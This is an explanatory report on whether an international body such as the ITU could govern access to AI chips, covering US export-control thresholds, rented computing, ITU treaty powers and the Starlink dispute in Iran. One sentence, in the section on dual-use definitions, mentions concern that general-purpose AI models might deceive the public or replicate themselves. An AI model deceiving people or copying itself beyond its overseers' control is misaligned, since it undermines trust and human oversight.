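# Could an international body such as the ITU govern access to AI chips?

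## What AI chips are and what it means to govern access to them

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that artificial intelligence requires. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, where they train AI models (adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs are useful) and then run them for customers. The chips have both civilian and military uses. Firms in a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, control the supply. Since October 2022 the United States has used its position in the supply chain to restrict who may buy the chips. It is an open question whether an international body, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), could make these decisions instead.

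The ITU is the United Nations agency that coordinates radio spectrum and satellite orbits and publishes technical standards. It already administers the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on a scarce resource, but its legal powers may not cover chips.

The closest existing arrangement for goods of this kind is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members agree on lists of arms and sensitive technology whose export they should license. They make decisions by consensus, and each member applies the lists through its own law.

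### What the chip does

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers. To answer a question or label an image, a computer turns the input into numbers too, multiplies them by the model's numbers, adds up the products, and repeats this for each layer of the model. Each multiplication is simple, but there are a great many of them. Most do not depend on one another's results, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time.

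Analysts now commonly count AI computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100, an American chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, estimates that an H100 costs about $25,000 and draws 700 watts. Its *AI Chip Owners* compares other chips with the H100 by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

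The same chip can do this arithmetic for a model that reads X-rays in a hospital, a chatbot, or a program that picks out targets in drone footage for a weapons programme. These uses differ in the numbers that an operator loads onto the chip, and the operator can replace those numbers in minutes. A customs officer who opened a crate of chips could therefore identify their make but not what they would be used for.

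Most AI chips are used commercially. The big cloud companies rent them out, train their own models on them, and use them to run advertising, recommendation and search systems. Epoch AI cannot tell which of these uses takes the most chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent nearly all the chips they use. This matters for any access rule because the company that buys a chip is often not the one that uses it, and the two may be in different countries.

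### What "dual-use" means, and to whom

Lawyers call goods with both civilian and military applications dual-use, but the term's scope varies between legal frameworks. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 brief from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, starts from the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition, which covers goods, software and technology that can serve civilian and military purposes, typically by helping someone to make weapons. US rules on pathogen research use the term for work that might harm public health, crops, animals or the environment. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, applied it to general-purpose AI models, partly because they might deceive the public or replicate themselves. The EU's AI Act covers some of the same dangers but does not call the models dual-use.

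The differences reflect each law's purpose. Wassenaar is meant to keep military technology out of the wrong hands, so its test is military use. A health regulator is concerned about an escaped virus whether or not an army is involved. AI chips fit awkwardly into either approach because they can contribute to almost any harm that software can do.

The choice of definition also determines what a government may lawfully restrict. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the US Commerce Department broadened its reading of an existing rule in October 2022. The rule barred Americans from supporting foreign work on weapons of mass destruction without a licence. The department decided that helping to make advanced chips in China could count as such support, a reading that CSIS calls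 novel. Most US allies could not have done the same, because they can restrict goods that are not on their control lists only when the end use involves weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. States negotiating a common regime would therefore start with different legal powers, as well as different fears.

Several American universities hold between 100 and 300 H100s for research, and the Centre for Future Generations suggests that treating every chip as dual-use may be an overreaction. On this view, the danger comes from large clusters, which is why regulators have turned to performance thresholds.

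### Where the chips come from

CSIS cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the product reaches a customer. A few stages of this supply chain matter far more than the rest.

**Design** is mostly American. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* tracks two other designers, America's AMD and China's Huawei.

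**Fabrication**, or making chips from a design, is concentrated in Taiwan. Most chip designers own no factories and hire a contract manufacturer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 72.5% of contract manufacturing revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by South Korea's Samsung with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, as The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports. These figures cover all contract chipmaking, including phone processors. TSMC's share of AI chips alone is probably higher, since demand for AI servers has filled its most advanced production lines.

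**High-bandwidth memory** consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. South Korean firms dominate the market. Samsung raised its share of revenue to 33% in the second quarter of 2026 (Jie, 2026, *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*). SK hynix, also South Korean, had 50%, and the American firm Micron had 18% (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*).

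**Lithography machines** print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. No other stage has a supplier with a complete monopoly.

### Why this makes control possible

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms. Inspectors can detect it, because large training runs need buildings full of hardware and a lot of electricity, and they can count it. Suppliers can also withhold it from someone, which is hardly possible with software that anyone can copy.

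Exclusion works only because so few suppliers exist. The United States exploits this through its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software falls under the rule even if no American company takes part in the sale. A foreign firm that breaks the rule may be added to the Entity List, a US register of restricted parties, and lose its American suppliers. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece on the international-law site Völkerrechtsblog, notes that this would be an existential threat to most technology firms.

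AI chips also have few large buyers. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could cover most of the existing stock by dealing with these five companies.

An international body would need the help of only a few governments to govern access to AI chips, but it would need every one of them. Any government that hosts a stage of chip production that has no substitute can make the regime fail by staying out. Taiwan, which hosts the most important factories, has no seat in the UN or the ITU.

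### Why it may not last

The market figures do not, on their face, support Ansari's argument that the period in which concentrated manufacturing allows control through hardware is closing. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*) and has kept rising since. SK hynix's share of high-bandwidth memory fell from 64% to 50% in a year, but most of that went to Samsung, and South Korea's combined share grew from 79% to 83%. Google is a real challenger to Nvidia. Its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s and double that of the previous quarter (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). But Google is also an American company and is subject to the same export law.

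The argument that the window for governing access to AI chips is closing has to rest on China. World market share is a poor guide to China's progress, because a country under export controls needs to supply itself and does not need to win customers abroad.

On that test the evidence is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped below 60% and that Chinese firms delivered 1.65 million AI chips, while putting them five to ten years behind Nvidia and AMD in data-centre chips. That gap looks too wide if the measure is raw arithmetic. Epoch AI's figures credit Huawei's Ascend 910C, a chip of 2024, with roughly three quarters of the H100's peak speed, which would put it some two years behind. (Peak speed leaves out software and memory, where the distance may be greater.)

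Volume seems to be the harder constraint. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The situation in memory is similar. In the third quarter of 2026, the Chinese firm CXMT held 9% of the market for DRAM, the type of working memory from which high-bandwidth memory is made. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) includes a forecast that CXMT's share could shrink as the Korean firms ship their newest high-bandwidth product. But CXMT is pursuing a second factory in Beijing that would bring its monthly output close to Samsung's. An analyst in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) considers it a matter of time before CXMT becomes one of the top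 three makers.

So the concentration is still intact in late 2026, but it is unclear how many more years it will last. That matters because an international regime would be slow to build. Ansari cites an estimate that metering devices inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, a total of five and a half to eight years before they could support a treaty.

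### Standards, export controls and allocation

Proposals for governing chips often run together three instruments that do different work.

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, or lets people measure the same thing in the same way. An ITU standard might specify how a chip should report its location. The ITU calls its standards Recommendations. They are voluntary unless a state writes them into national law, and a standard alone does not prevent anyone from buying chips.

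An export control is a national rule that requires a seller to get a licence before sending listed goods abroad. CSIS sorts American export controls by what triggers them: the item, the buyer, the intended use, or a service that an American provides. These controls can block a sale but don't oblige anyone to sell, so even a country with a clean record has no right to receive chips.

Allocation means dividing a limited supply among claimants. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May, has come closest to doing this for chips. According to Völkerrechtsblog's summary, the rule had three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while states under arms embargoes, including China, faced a presumption of refusal. Every other country could import a total of about 50,000 H100-equivalents from 2025 to 2027 before further licensing applied, and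 could double that limit by aligning its own controls with American security standards.

Even this was an export control that only partly allocated chips, since it set ceilings but didn't guarantee anyone a delivery. The fixed cap also soon became small relative to chip shipments. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom's shipments of Google chips came to forty times one country's three-year cap.

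The distinction matters for the ITU, which writes standards and coordinates claims to spectrum and orbits but does not license exports. Its experience with radio frequencies does not necessarily apply to chips, which private firms make and sell.

A multilateral arrangement is open to all states, while a plurilateral one is limited to a chosen group, such as the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which reportedly agreed to restrict chipmaking equipment. Export control specialists use "multilateral" more loosely. CSIS, for example, applies it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which most states have never joined. A smaller group can move faster and exclude rivals, but the states outside it have no say in rules that restrict what they can buy.

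### The four jobs of a regime

Whichever instrument and membership the states choose, a regime governing chips has to define what it covers, decide who gets access, verify that buyers keep to the terms, and respond when they do not.

Defining what to govern means writing a rule that covers the chips of concern without restricting the rest of the electronics trade, and deciding whether renting a chip by the hour counts as access. Deciding who gets chips requires a principle, such as a quota, a blacklist, or a promise to accept inspection, and someone with the authority to apply it. Both tasks are political. Engineers can advise on them, but no technical method can determine which countries deserve trust.

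Present controls are weakest at verification. Ansari observes that they depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it is sent on through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power through the cloud. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of this.

How an enforcer can respond to a breach depends on what it can take away. The United States can bar a foreign firm from the American market, but an international body has no market of its own, so it would have to rely on its members, especially the few that make the chips, to impose penalties.

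## Deciding which chips and data centres the rules cover

Exporters need to know before shipping whether the law treats their processors as advanced AI chips. Governments specify which goods are covered in a control list, which describes them by measurable properties. For AI chips, the United States relies mainly on how much arithmetic a chip can do, both in total and per square millimetre of silicon.

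### Giving a chip a score

The measure of arithmetic is Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 989 trillion figure is the "dense" rate, which applies when the chip carries out every multiplication. Makers also advertise a "sparse" rate, twice as high, for models in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip, but TPP doesn't count it.

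Multiplying a chip's operations per second by their bit length stops a maker from lowering the score by quoting a different precision. The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, so its score is about 15,800 at either precision.

The US rule of October 2022 used a similar measure, but exporters complained that they could calculate it in several ways. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed and, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, replaced the measure with total processing performance (TPP).

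Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 19. Density matters because splitting a chip into smaller ones lowers the TPP of each but not the density. If Nvidia cut the H100's design into eight small chips and sold them to a customer who wired them together again, each would have a TPP of only 1,978 but still have a density of about 19.

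The 2023 rule combined the two measures as follows for chips that makers design or market for data centres:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 4,800 or more | any |
| Stricter | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Looser | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Looser | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The US rules of 2026 still refer to these categories. Under the 2023 rule, an exporter seeking to send China a chip in the stricter category faced a presumption of refusal. For a chip in the looser category, the exporter could notify the bureau and ship if the bureau did not object within 25 days.

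The eight small chips would all fall in the stricter category because of their density. If Nvidia had cut the design into ten, each piece would have a TPP of about 1,580 and would not be covered. Wiring more pieces together costs money and reduces speed, so the density test makes this kind of evasion harder, but it can't prevent it.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The bureau added this exemption to keep the list from covering more and more ordinary processors as they improved. It also makes a chip's legal status depend partly on how its maker markets it, which no laboratory can measure.

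### How makers design to the line

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP and could move data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the second limit because a large training run spreads one model over many chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

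Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which did the same AI arithmetic as the A100 but had a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It also slowed the H100's links to 400 and sold that version as the H800. Both chips were legal, and the slower links did not prevent the Chinese developer DeepSeek from training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

By then the United States had changed the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in October 2023 that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. It brought the A800 and H800 under control by dropping the link-speed test, and it added a test based on performance density.

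Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below two thresholds in the new table, so it belongs in neither category. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and the threshold is 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, and the threshold is 3.2.

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with the H100's 3,350. When a chatbot writes an answer, the chip has to fetch the model's numbers from memory again for each new piece of text, so memory speed, which TPP does not measure, often matters more than arithmetic speed. The US government required a licence for the H20 anyway in April 2025, and agreed that summer to grant some licences.

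In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption of refusal for exports from the United States to China of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials now review those applications case by case. Introl's company blog post *BIS Reverses Course* lists the TPP of Nvidia's H200 as 15,832 and that of AMD's MI325X as 20,800, about 1% under the limit. Only models already on sale in the United States when the rule came out qualify, so makers have little room to design new chips that fall just under the limits.

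### Chips, clusters and rented computing

A big advantage of a per-chip threshold is that someone can check it once, before the chip leaves the country. The January 2026 rule requires an independent laboratory to test samples from every shipment to China. But a per-chip threshold applies regardless of quantity. Under the 2023 table, a Chinese company could buy one H20 or a hundred thousand, while a Chinese university that wanted eight H100s faced the same presumption of refusal as a military laboratory that wanted thousands.

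Regulators can instead set a limit for the cluster, the group of chips that work together. The October 2022 rule did this for supercomputers, alongside its limit for individual chips. It defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (KPMG, 2022). That is roughly the volume of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high.

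A cluster is closer to what governments worry about, but it can change after the sale. One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that a Chinese operator could buy a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it later with another supplier's parts, so the exporter would need a new statement from every customer for every transaction. The bureau replied that it did not expect this and would keep adding known supercomputer operators to the Entity List.

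Under an older US licensing practice, an applicant seeking to upgrade a customer's system had to declare the combined rating of the existing system and the addition. If the customer owned a system rated at 69,000 and wanted to add 140,000, the applicant had to declare 209,000. This works well enough as long as the customer tells the truth about what it owns.

It is also hard to define where a cluster begins and ends. In 2023 the bureau's definition of a supercomputer excluded computers connected over long distances through the internet. By 2026 the bureau had decided that separate data centres could count as one supercomputer.

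Neither kind of limit covers rented computing if the law applies only to the delivery of hardware. A Chinese company can run its work on chips in Malaysia without importing anything. A public commenter on the 2022 rule pointed this out and added that even members of the Wassenaar Arrangement might sell such access. The bureau replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do.

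Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to data centres built to rent computing to Chinese firms, though smuggling probably accounts for some of the imports.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The United States has now extended its controls to renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that it will provide a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. (The official text speaks of "super intelligence" chips, because a presidential order has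 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in US rules.)

The bureau filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). As an interim final rule, it already binds exporters, but the bureau may revise it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such companies have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

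A "significant" volume is more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. TechCrunch put it at about 750 H100s or H200s, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*. The limit applies to the computing that the data centre provides to these customers, whatever the size of the site. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese firms without exceeding the limit.

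At the prices and power ratings that Epoch AI gives for the H100, 758 of them would cost about $19 million and draw about half a megawatt. For comparison, Thailand approved a policy in November 2026 that sorts data centres into seven classes by electrical load. The lowest is below 0.5 megawatts and the highest begins at 200, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand’s Cabinet Approves New Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026). The American limit therefore catches quite small rentals by the standards of the industry. (Electrical load is itself a possible yardstick for an international rule. An inspector can read a meter more easily than count chips, but the meter can't distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers.)

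Yet 758 H100s are enough to train a capable model. DeepSeek reported that V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, which a customer renting just under the limit could supply in about five months, assuming that H100s work at least as fast as the H800s DeepSeek used. The leading models of 2026 need far more, so the limit would slow a Chinese developer at the frontier much more than one content to be two years behind it.

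An obvious way around the rule is to split the rental. The rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as sites networked to share resources and balance work as a single system. One provider therefore can't avoid it by dividing a customer's chips among its own connected buildings, but the customer can apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. Training one model across them would be slow and difficult, but running finished models on them would not be.

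The rule also covers chips already in place. If a foreign data centre later begins to rent restricted amounts of computing power to a Chinese firm, its owner or operator needs authorisation, even if it took no part in the original export. Exporters must ask data centres how they check their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reads the rule as presuming that an exporter knows of the forbidden use if the data centre cannot or will not answer. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) treats silence as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

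One exemption again depends on how chips are used, which is hard to judge. A data centre needs no licence for computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees, as long as someone files a report with the bureau. Because the same chips can be used for other purposes, whoever enforces this exemption has to know what software is running.

The bureau also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. Its 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight reports that the bureau now reads those words as covering a remote customer that used more than half of a data centre's computing. According to the National Law Review, this will probably surprise many companies, since the 2023 text did not mention renting. States negotiating an agreement would be wise to settle points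 like this in the text, because they may have no common court to rule on them later.

### How thresholds age

A fixed threshold becomes too strict as hardware improves, because ordinary products begin to cross it. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,300, so the 4,800 limit covered it from October 2023. (Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China by the end of that year.) The threshold also becomes too lenient as software improves, because developers can do more with chips that remain below it. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out.

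Governments can keep a numerical threshold until it causes problems and then replace it. In the meantime, exporters know what the rule covers, and a court can apply it without hearing from engineers. However, every revision becomes a political decision. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defending the H200 decision by arguing that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the same rule also requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and it limits shipments of each product to China to half of what American customers have received. These conditions are industrial policy, and would be difficult to justify to other states as technical updates.

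An index would avoid repeated decisions by tying the threshold to the best chips on the market. In 2022, a TPP of 4,800 was about 30% of the H100's score. If a treaty had set the threshold at 30% of the leading chip's score, it would now be about 11,000, based on Google's TPUv7, which has about 2.3 times the H100's computing power. Anyone could then buy an A100, even though it is as powerful as it was when the United States first restricted it.

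Whether that is a good result depends on what the control is for. If the aim is to keep a rival some years behind, the threshold should rise with the frontier, and an index does this automatically. If the aim is to keep a particular capability out of reach, such as help with designing a weapon, the threshold should stay where it is or even fall as software improves. American officials have given both reasons for their controls. Members of a treaty would have to choose between these aims before the treaty could use an index.

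Expert review can account for features that a formula leaves out, such as the H20's fast memory. The United States already uses it to some extent. The Bureau of Industry and Security consulted its technical advisory committees extensively before it revised the chip thresholds in 2023. However, the people who understand AI chips best tend to work for companies that make or buy them. A firm planning a chip several years ahead would also find review less predictable than an index.

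The Wassenaar Arrangement is a useful precedent for an international body changing its measure of computing power. In December 2005 its members agreed to replace their existing formula, Composite Theoretical Performance, with Adjusted Peak Performance, and to set new control levels. The United States put the change into its own law in April 2006, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records. So states can agree on a technical measure of this kind and apply it within months. But the old formula had been in use for more than a decade, while computers changed enormously.

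### What an international committee would change

A committee of engineers from several countries could do some of this better than the US government. It could publish one method for calculating TPP, memory speed and cluster size, so that a chip had the same score everywhere. The 2022 formula caused confusion even within one legal system, and dozens of national versions would cause more. The committee could also approve testing laboratories in several countries. The January 2026 rule accepts only laboratories with headquarters in the United States, and China would hardly accept their test results for a Chinese chip.

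A common international register might be most useful for rented computing. A firm that rents from unconnected providers in Malaysia, Brazil and France may stay below the limit with each of them, and no single provider can see the total. If governments reported large rentals to the register in total processing performance (TPP), someone could add them up. The United States has made a small start on this kind of reporting. According to the National Law Review, exporters must file monthly reports for some shipments to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, listing each product's TPP and quantity. States and cloud companies might refuse to share such commercially sensitive information with an international body, and a register with large gaps would be little use.

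The committee would almost certainly be slower than the United States to update its rules, particularly if it needed every member's consent, as the Wassenaar Arrangement does. The United States revised its chip thresholds within about a year of discovering that Nvidia could design around them. But its Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged the problem of rented computing in October 2023 and did not write a specific rule for it until November 2026.

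An open negotiation would also give buyers warning. When companies asked for longer notice of new controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Talks on a new international threshold could easily last longer than six months, and anyone who expected to lose access would spend that time buying. The committee could reduce this problem by agreeing in public on how to measure chips and clusters, while the governments that control the supply kept the power to change the thresholds at short notice. That would preserve the speed of national controls, but it would also leave the decision that importing states care about most with the few governments that make it now.

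## Checking whether the ITU has the legal power

No state or author appears to have formally proposed that the ITU decide who gets AI chips, though some people want the ITU to do more about AI and others want to govern AI through its chips.

Hill (2025) comes closest to a treaty proposal in *Call for AI Red Lines*, a paper for the expert group that reviews one of the ITU's treaties. Hill wants governments to ensure that no AI system has full autonomous control of critical parts of the international telecommunication network, and that the builders of AI used in that network are responsible for its output. These rules would bind states, but they concern the software that runs networks, so a company could comply with all of them and still sell chips to anyone.

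Several member states made a more modest suggestion in the ITU's *Proposal to establish a Working Group on Artificial Intelligence under Council* (2024). The working group would have given governments a regular place to discuss AI under the Council, the 48 states that govern the ITU between its main conferences.

One proposal that does start from chips is Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, described in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication. Chips for Peace would have the United States and its allies use their leverage over the semiconductor supply chain to promote safety standards, share the benefits of AI and prevent its uncontrolled spread. Because it relies on states that already have this leverage, the plan does not need a UN agency.

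An international organisation has the powers that its members give it by treaty, and the ITU's members have set out its powers in a constitution. The opinion piece *The UN's AI Leadership* (CircleID, 2024) gives a poor account of this law. It argues that the ITU has already taken on a mandate to coordinate AI safety worldwide, because industry leaders and UN agencies were present when it did so and nobody objected.

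### A treaty about telecommunication

The ITU's Constitution is its basic treaty and takes precedence over its other treaties. Article 1 lists the organisation's purposes, which include cooperation in telecommunications, technical help for developing countries, the allocation of radio frequencies and worldwide technical standards. Almost every item concerns telecommunication. An annex defines this as the transmission, emission or reception of signs, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. ("Intelligence" here has its older meaning of information.)

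An AI chip multiplies numbers, which is not transmission. The chips in a cluster do send one another results through cables, which could be called telecommunication on a broad reading, but that reading would also make the ITU responsible for laptops and washing machines. Article 6 supports a narrower reading, because it obliges states to apply the treaties to installations that provide international services or might interfere with another country's radio. The cables inside a data centre normally do neither.

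Renting out chips fits the ITU's powers better. When a Chinese company runs its work on chips in Malaysia, its data and results cross borders, which is telecommunication under any interpretation. The ITU's members could plausibly make rules for this traffic, but the ITU Constitution already lets each state decide whether to cut it off. Under Article 34, a government may cut private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security. Under Article 35, it may suspend international service for particular connections if it immediately notifies the other members. Malaysia could therefore disconnect a foreign customer without the ITU's permission, and the ITU could not force it to do so.

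The purposes in Article 1 also favour spreading technology. One is to extend the benefits of new telecommunication technologies to "all the world's inhabitants", and the ITU's development arm has the task of speeding up the transfer of suitable technologies to developing countries. One of the resolutions that ITU (2022) published after the conference before last covers non-discriminatory access to modern facilities and technology transfer, "on mutually agreed terms". A scheme that promised every country some chips would fit these texts better than one that withheld chips from certain countries. But a seller who does not agree to the terms can refuse, so even this resolution gives nobody a right to receive anything.

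The ITU's work already extends beyond its definition of telecommunication. The most recent amendment marked in the Constitution dates from 2010, but members' resolutions now routinely use the broader term "telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), which could easily include data centres. Members can therefore stretch the mandate without amending the treaty, as long as no member objects strongly. This has worked for training courses and technical studies. It would be unlikely to work for a rule that cost a producer state's companies billions of dollars in sales, because that state would object on the basis of the Constitution's text.

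### What the resolutions on AI add

In 2022, the ITU's members passed Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies*, their first resolution specifically about AI, according to Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*. It directs the ITU to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and to help build networks on which people can deploy AI. The activities it lists are mostly studies, information-sharing and training, and it does not mention chips. It limits this work to the ITU's existing "mandate and core competencies", so it does not give the ITU any new power.

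Some who lobbied on the resolution wanted it to be narrow. The American business association USCIB had been wary of bringing AI into the ITU's programme because it thought badly scoped policies could stifle innovation. It supported looking at how AI could make networks more efficient and give more people access to them, which is close to what the members adopted.

The conferences that run the ITU's technical sectors adopted two further resolutions. In 2024 the standards assembly in New Delhi adopted Resolution 101, which ITU (2025) describes as emphasising the ITU's role in establishing trusted AI standards. In 2025 the development conference in Baku adopted Resolution 91, after Egypt proposed a resolution on AI and delegates negotiated for more than ten days (MEA Tech Watch, *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*). The conference told the ITU's development arm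 to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. Neither meeting could have given the ITU power over chips, because the ITU Constitution requires their decisions to conform to it.

The Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets general policy and can amend the Constitution, was the one body that could have gone further. It met in Doha in November 2026, and IT-Online's summary of the outcomes gives no sign that it did. The 179 participating states agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards, and help developing countries build skills. Infocom reports that 158 of them signed the Final Acts, the conference's formal legal record. The summary may be incomplete, but a decision to control trade in AI chips would be a strange omission.

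European governments did not want the ITU to expand in this direction when they went to Doha. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) backs the ITU's AI role "within its mandate" and asks it not to duplicate the work of other organisations. As an example of that role, it cites work with other UN agencies on AI for sustainable development.

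### Which ITU texts bind a state

The ITU produces several kinds of text, and they differ a great deal in legal force:

| Text | Subject | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution and Convention | The ITU's purposes, organs and procedures | Yes, once they ratify |
| Radio Regulations | Radio frequencies and satellite orbits | Yes |
| International Telecommunication Regulations | International telecommunication services | Yes, but not all states accept the latest version |
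| Recommendations | Technical standards | No, unless a state writes them into its law |
| Opinions of the policy forum | Shared views on policy | No |

The ITU's members wrote its binding regulations to govern the use of telecommunications. Its voluntary texts could more easily cover chips. For example, a study group could write a Recommendation on how to measure a data centre's computing power, or the policy forum could adopt an Opinion on fair access to computing. According to IT-Online, the forum adopted five Opinions on other digital matters in Nassau two months before the Doha conference.

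Companies have a commercial reason to follow even a voluntary standard for network equipment, because products that ignore it may not connect to anyone else's. Chip sellers have no such reason to follow a voluntary limit on who may buy chips, because following it means losing customers.

Even the binding texts contain a large military exemption. Under Article 48, member states keep "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", though their armed forces must, as far as possible, follow rules on distress calls and avoid harmful interference. The exemption was probably needed to get armed forces to tolerate a radio treaty at all, and the treaty works well enough with it because most radio traffic is civilian. A chip agreement with the same exemption would be close to useless as a security measure, because military use is a large part of what worries supplier governments.

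The Constitution also provides few penalties. A member loses its vote if it owes two years' contributions, or if it signs the Constitution but fails to ratify it within two years of its entry into force. Under Article 39, members inform one another about breaches. They may settle disputes by negotiation, and if that fails, either side can go to arbitration. These provisions would not deter a government that had decided to let its companies sell chips to a barred buyer.

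### The Radio Regulations Board and Starlink in Iran

The Radio Regulations Board is the closest thing the ITU has to a court. Its 12 members work part-time and serve as individuals, and the ITU Constitution forbids them to take instructions from any government. They approve the detailed rules that officials use to register radio frequencies, and consider matters that those rules cannot settle. The Board also considers appeals in disputes and advises the conferences that revise the Radio Regulations (Business News This Week, 2026).

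A complaint from Iran has tested how far the Board's authority goes. Starlink, the American company SpaceX's satellite internet service, uses small terminals that customers can carry across a border. Under the Radio Regulations, nobody may operate such a terminal in a country without that country's authorisation. Iran had not authorised the terminals, but people were using them there. Norway is responsible at the ITU for the satellite filings under which Starlink operates, and the United States is listed on them as an associated government.

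The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* collects the Board's decisions on the Starlink case. The Board first considered the case in March 2023. That October, it asked Norway and the United States to take "immediate action to disable Starlink terminals" in Iran, de Selding reported in *International regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*.

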